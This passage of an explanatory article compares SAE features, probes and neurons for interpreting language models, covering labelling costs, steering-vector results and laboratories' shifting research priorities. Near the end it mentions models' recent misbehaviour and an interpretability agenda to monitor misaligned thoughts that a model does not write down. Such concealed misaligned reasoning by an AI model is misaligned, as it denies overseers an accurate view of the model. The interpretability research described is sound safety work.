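| Question | SAE features | Probes | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people explain it? | Often, but many features show no clear pattern | The concept comes first, but other concepts stay hidden | More often when judged by output |
| What can make the label wrong? | Narrow samples, absorption, splitting | Accidental differences in the training examples | Narrow samples, weak activations, several functions |
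| What costs money? | Training the SAE, then labelling | Labelled examples for every concept | Labelling only |
| Does it affect the model? | Some features and groups do | Not necessarily | It adds a known vector, but often shares a task with many others |

Neurons are already part of the model, but labelling them costs money. The figures from inneratom-ai imply that the largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons. At the Llama prices, labelling them all and running a detection test on the labels would cost about $8,000, or $16,000 with separate labels for each neuron's positive and negative poles. Having agents run experiments on every neuron would cost far more.

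Reconstruction error, absorption and features that disappear in a new training run are problems specific to SAEs, so a team that switches to neurons avoids all three. The team still has to decide which text to test labels on, how strict to make the test, and whether a neuron matters alone or only as part of a group.

Any method that gives a direction a single label may also mislabel it. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending on its strength, so a label that is right at one strength would be wrong at another. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer towards one task, but whose sum steers towards an unrelated one.

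Hewitt searched for vectors with this property, so ordinary features may rarely behave this way. When Mueller and colleagues steered SAE features in pairs, the effects were additive. Still, Hewitt's experiment is a good reason to test a steering label at several strengths, whether the direction comes from an SAE, a probe or a neuron.

### Changes of priority at the laboratories

Google DeepMind's team gave SAE research lower priority in 2025. Smith and colleagues said that their probing results alone wouldn't have justified the change, but that other groups had found similar problems with probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. They argued that if SAEs were a big advance, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they beat simple methods. They guessed that the field had invested too much in SAEs, but expected them to remain useful for exploring puzzling behaviour.

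The Google DeepMind team later criticized some of its own methods. It says it spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged them by how well they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity, without knowing how much any improvement mattered. It now advises starting with the simplest method that might work, and building a dataset when there is something clear to study.

Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire want to study the model's own neurons instead of what they call "a learned proxy". Kantamneni and colleagues are more cautious and don't rule out that SAEs help with tasks they didn't test.

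Anthropic's interpretability team, which built the 34-million-feature dictionary, has also changed its priorities. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main goal used to be to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring misaligned thoughts that a model doesn't write down and tracing the causes of bad behaviour.

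Lindsey's reasons include recent incidents of misbehaviour and models that do more of their reasoning internally. These are reasons to want results sooner, so they would count equally against a long project to label every neuron and one to label every SAE feature.
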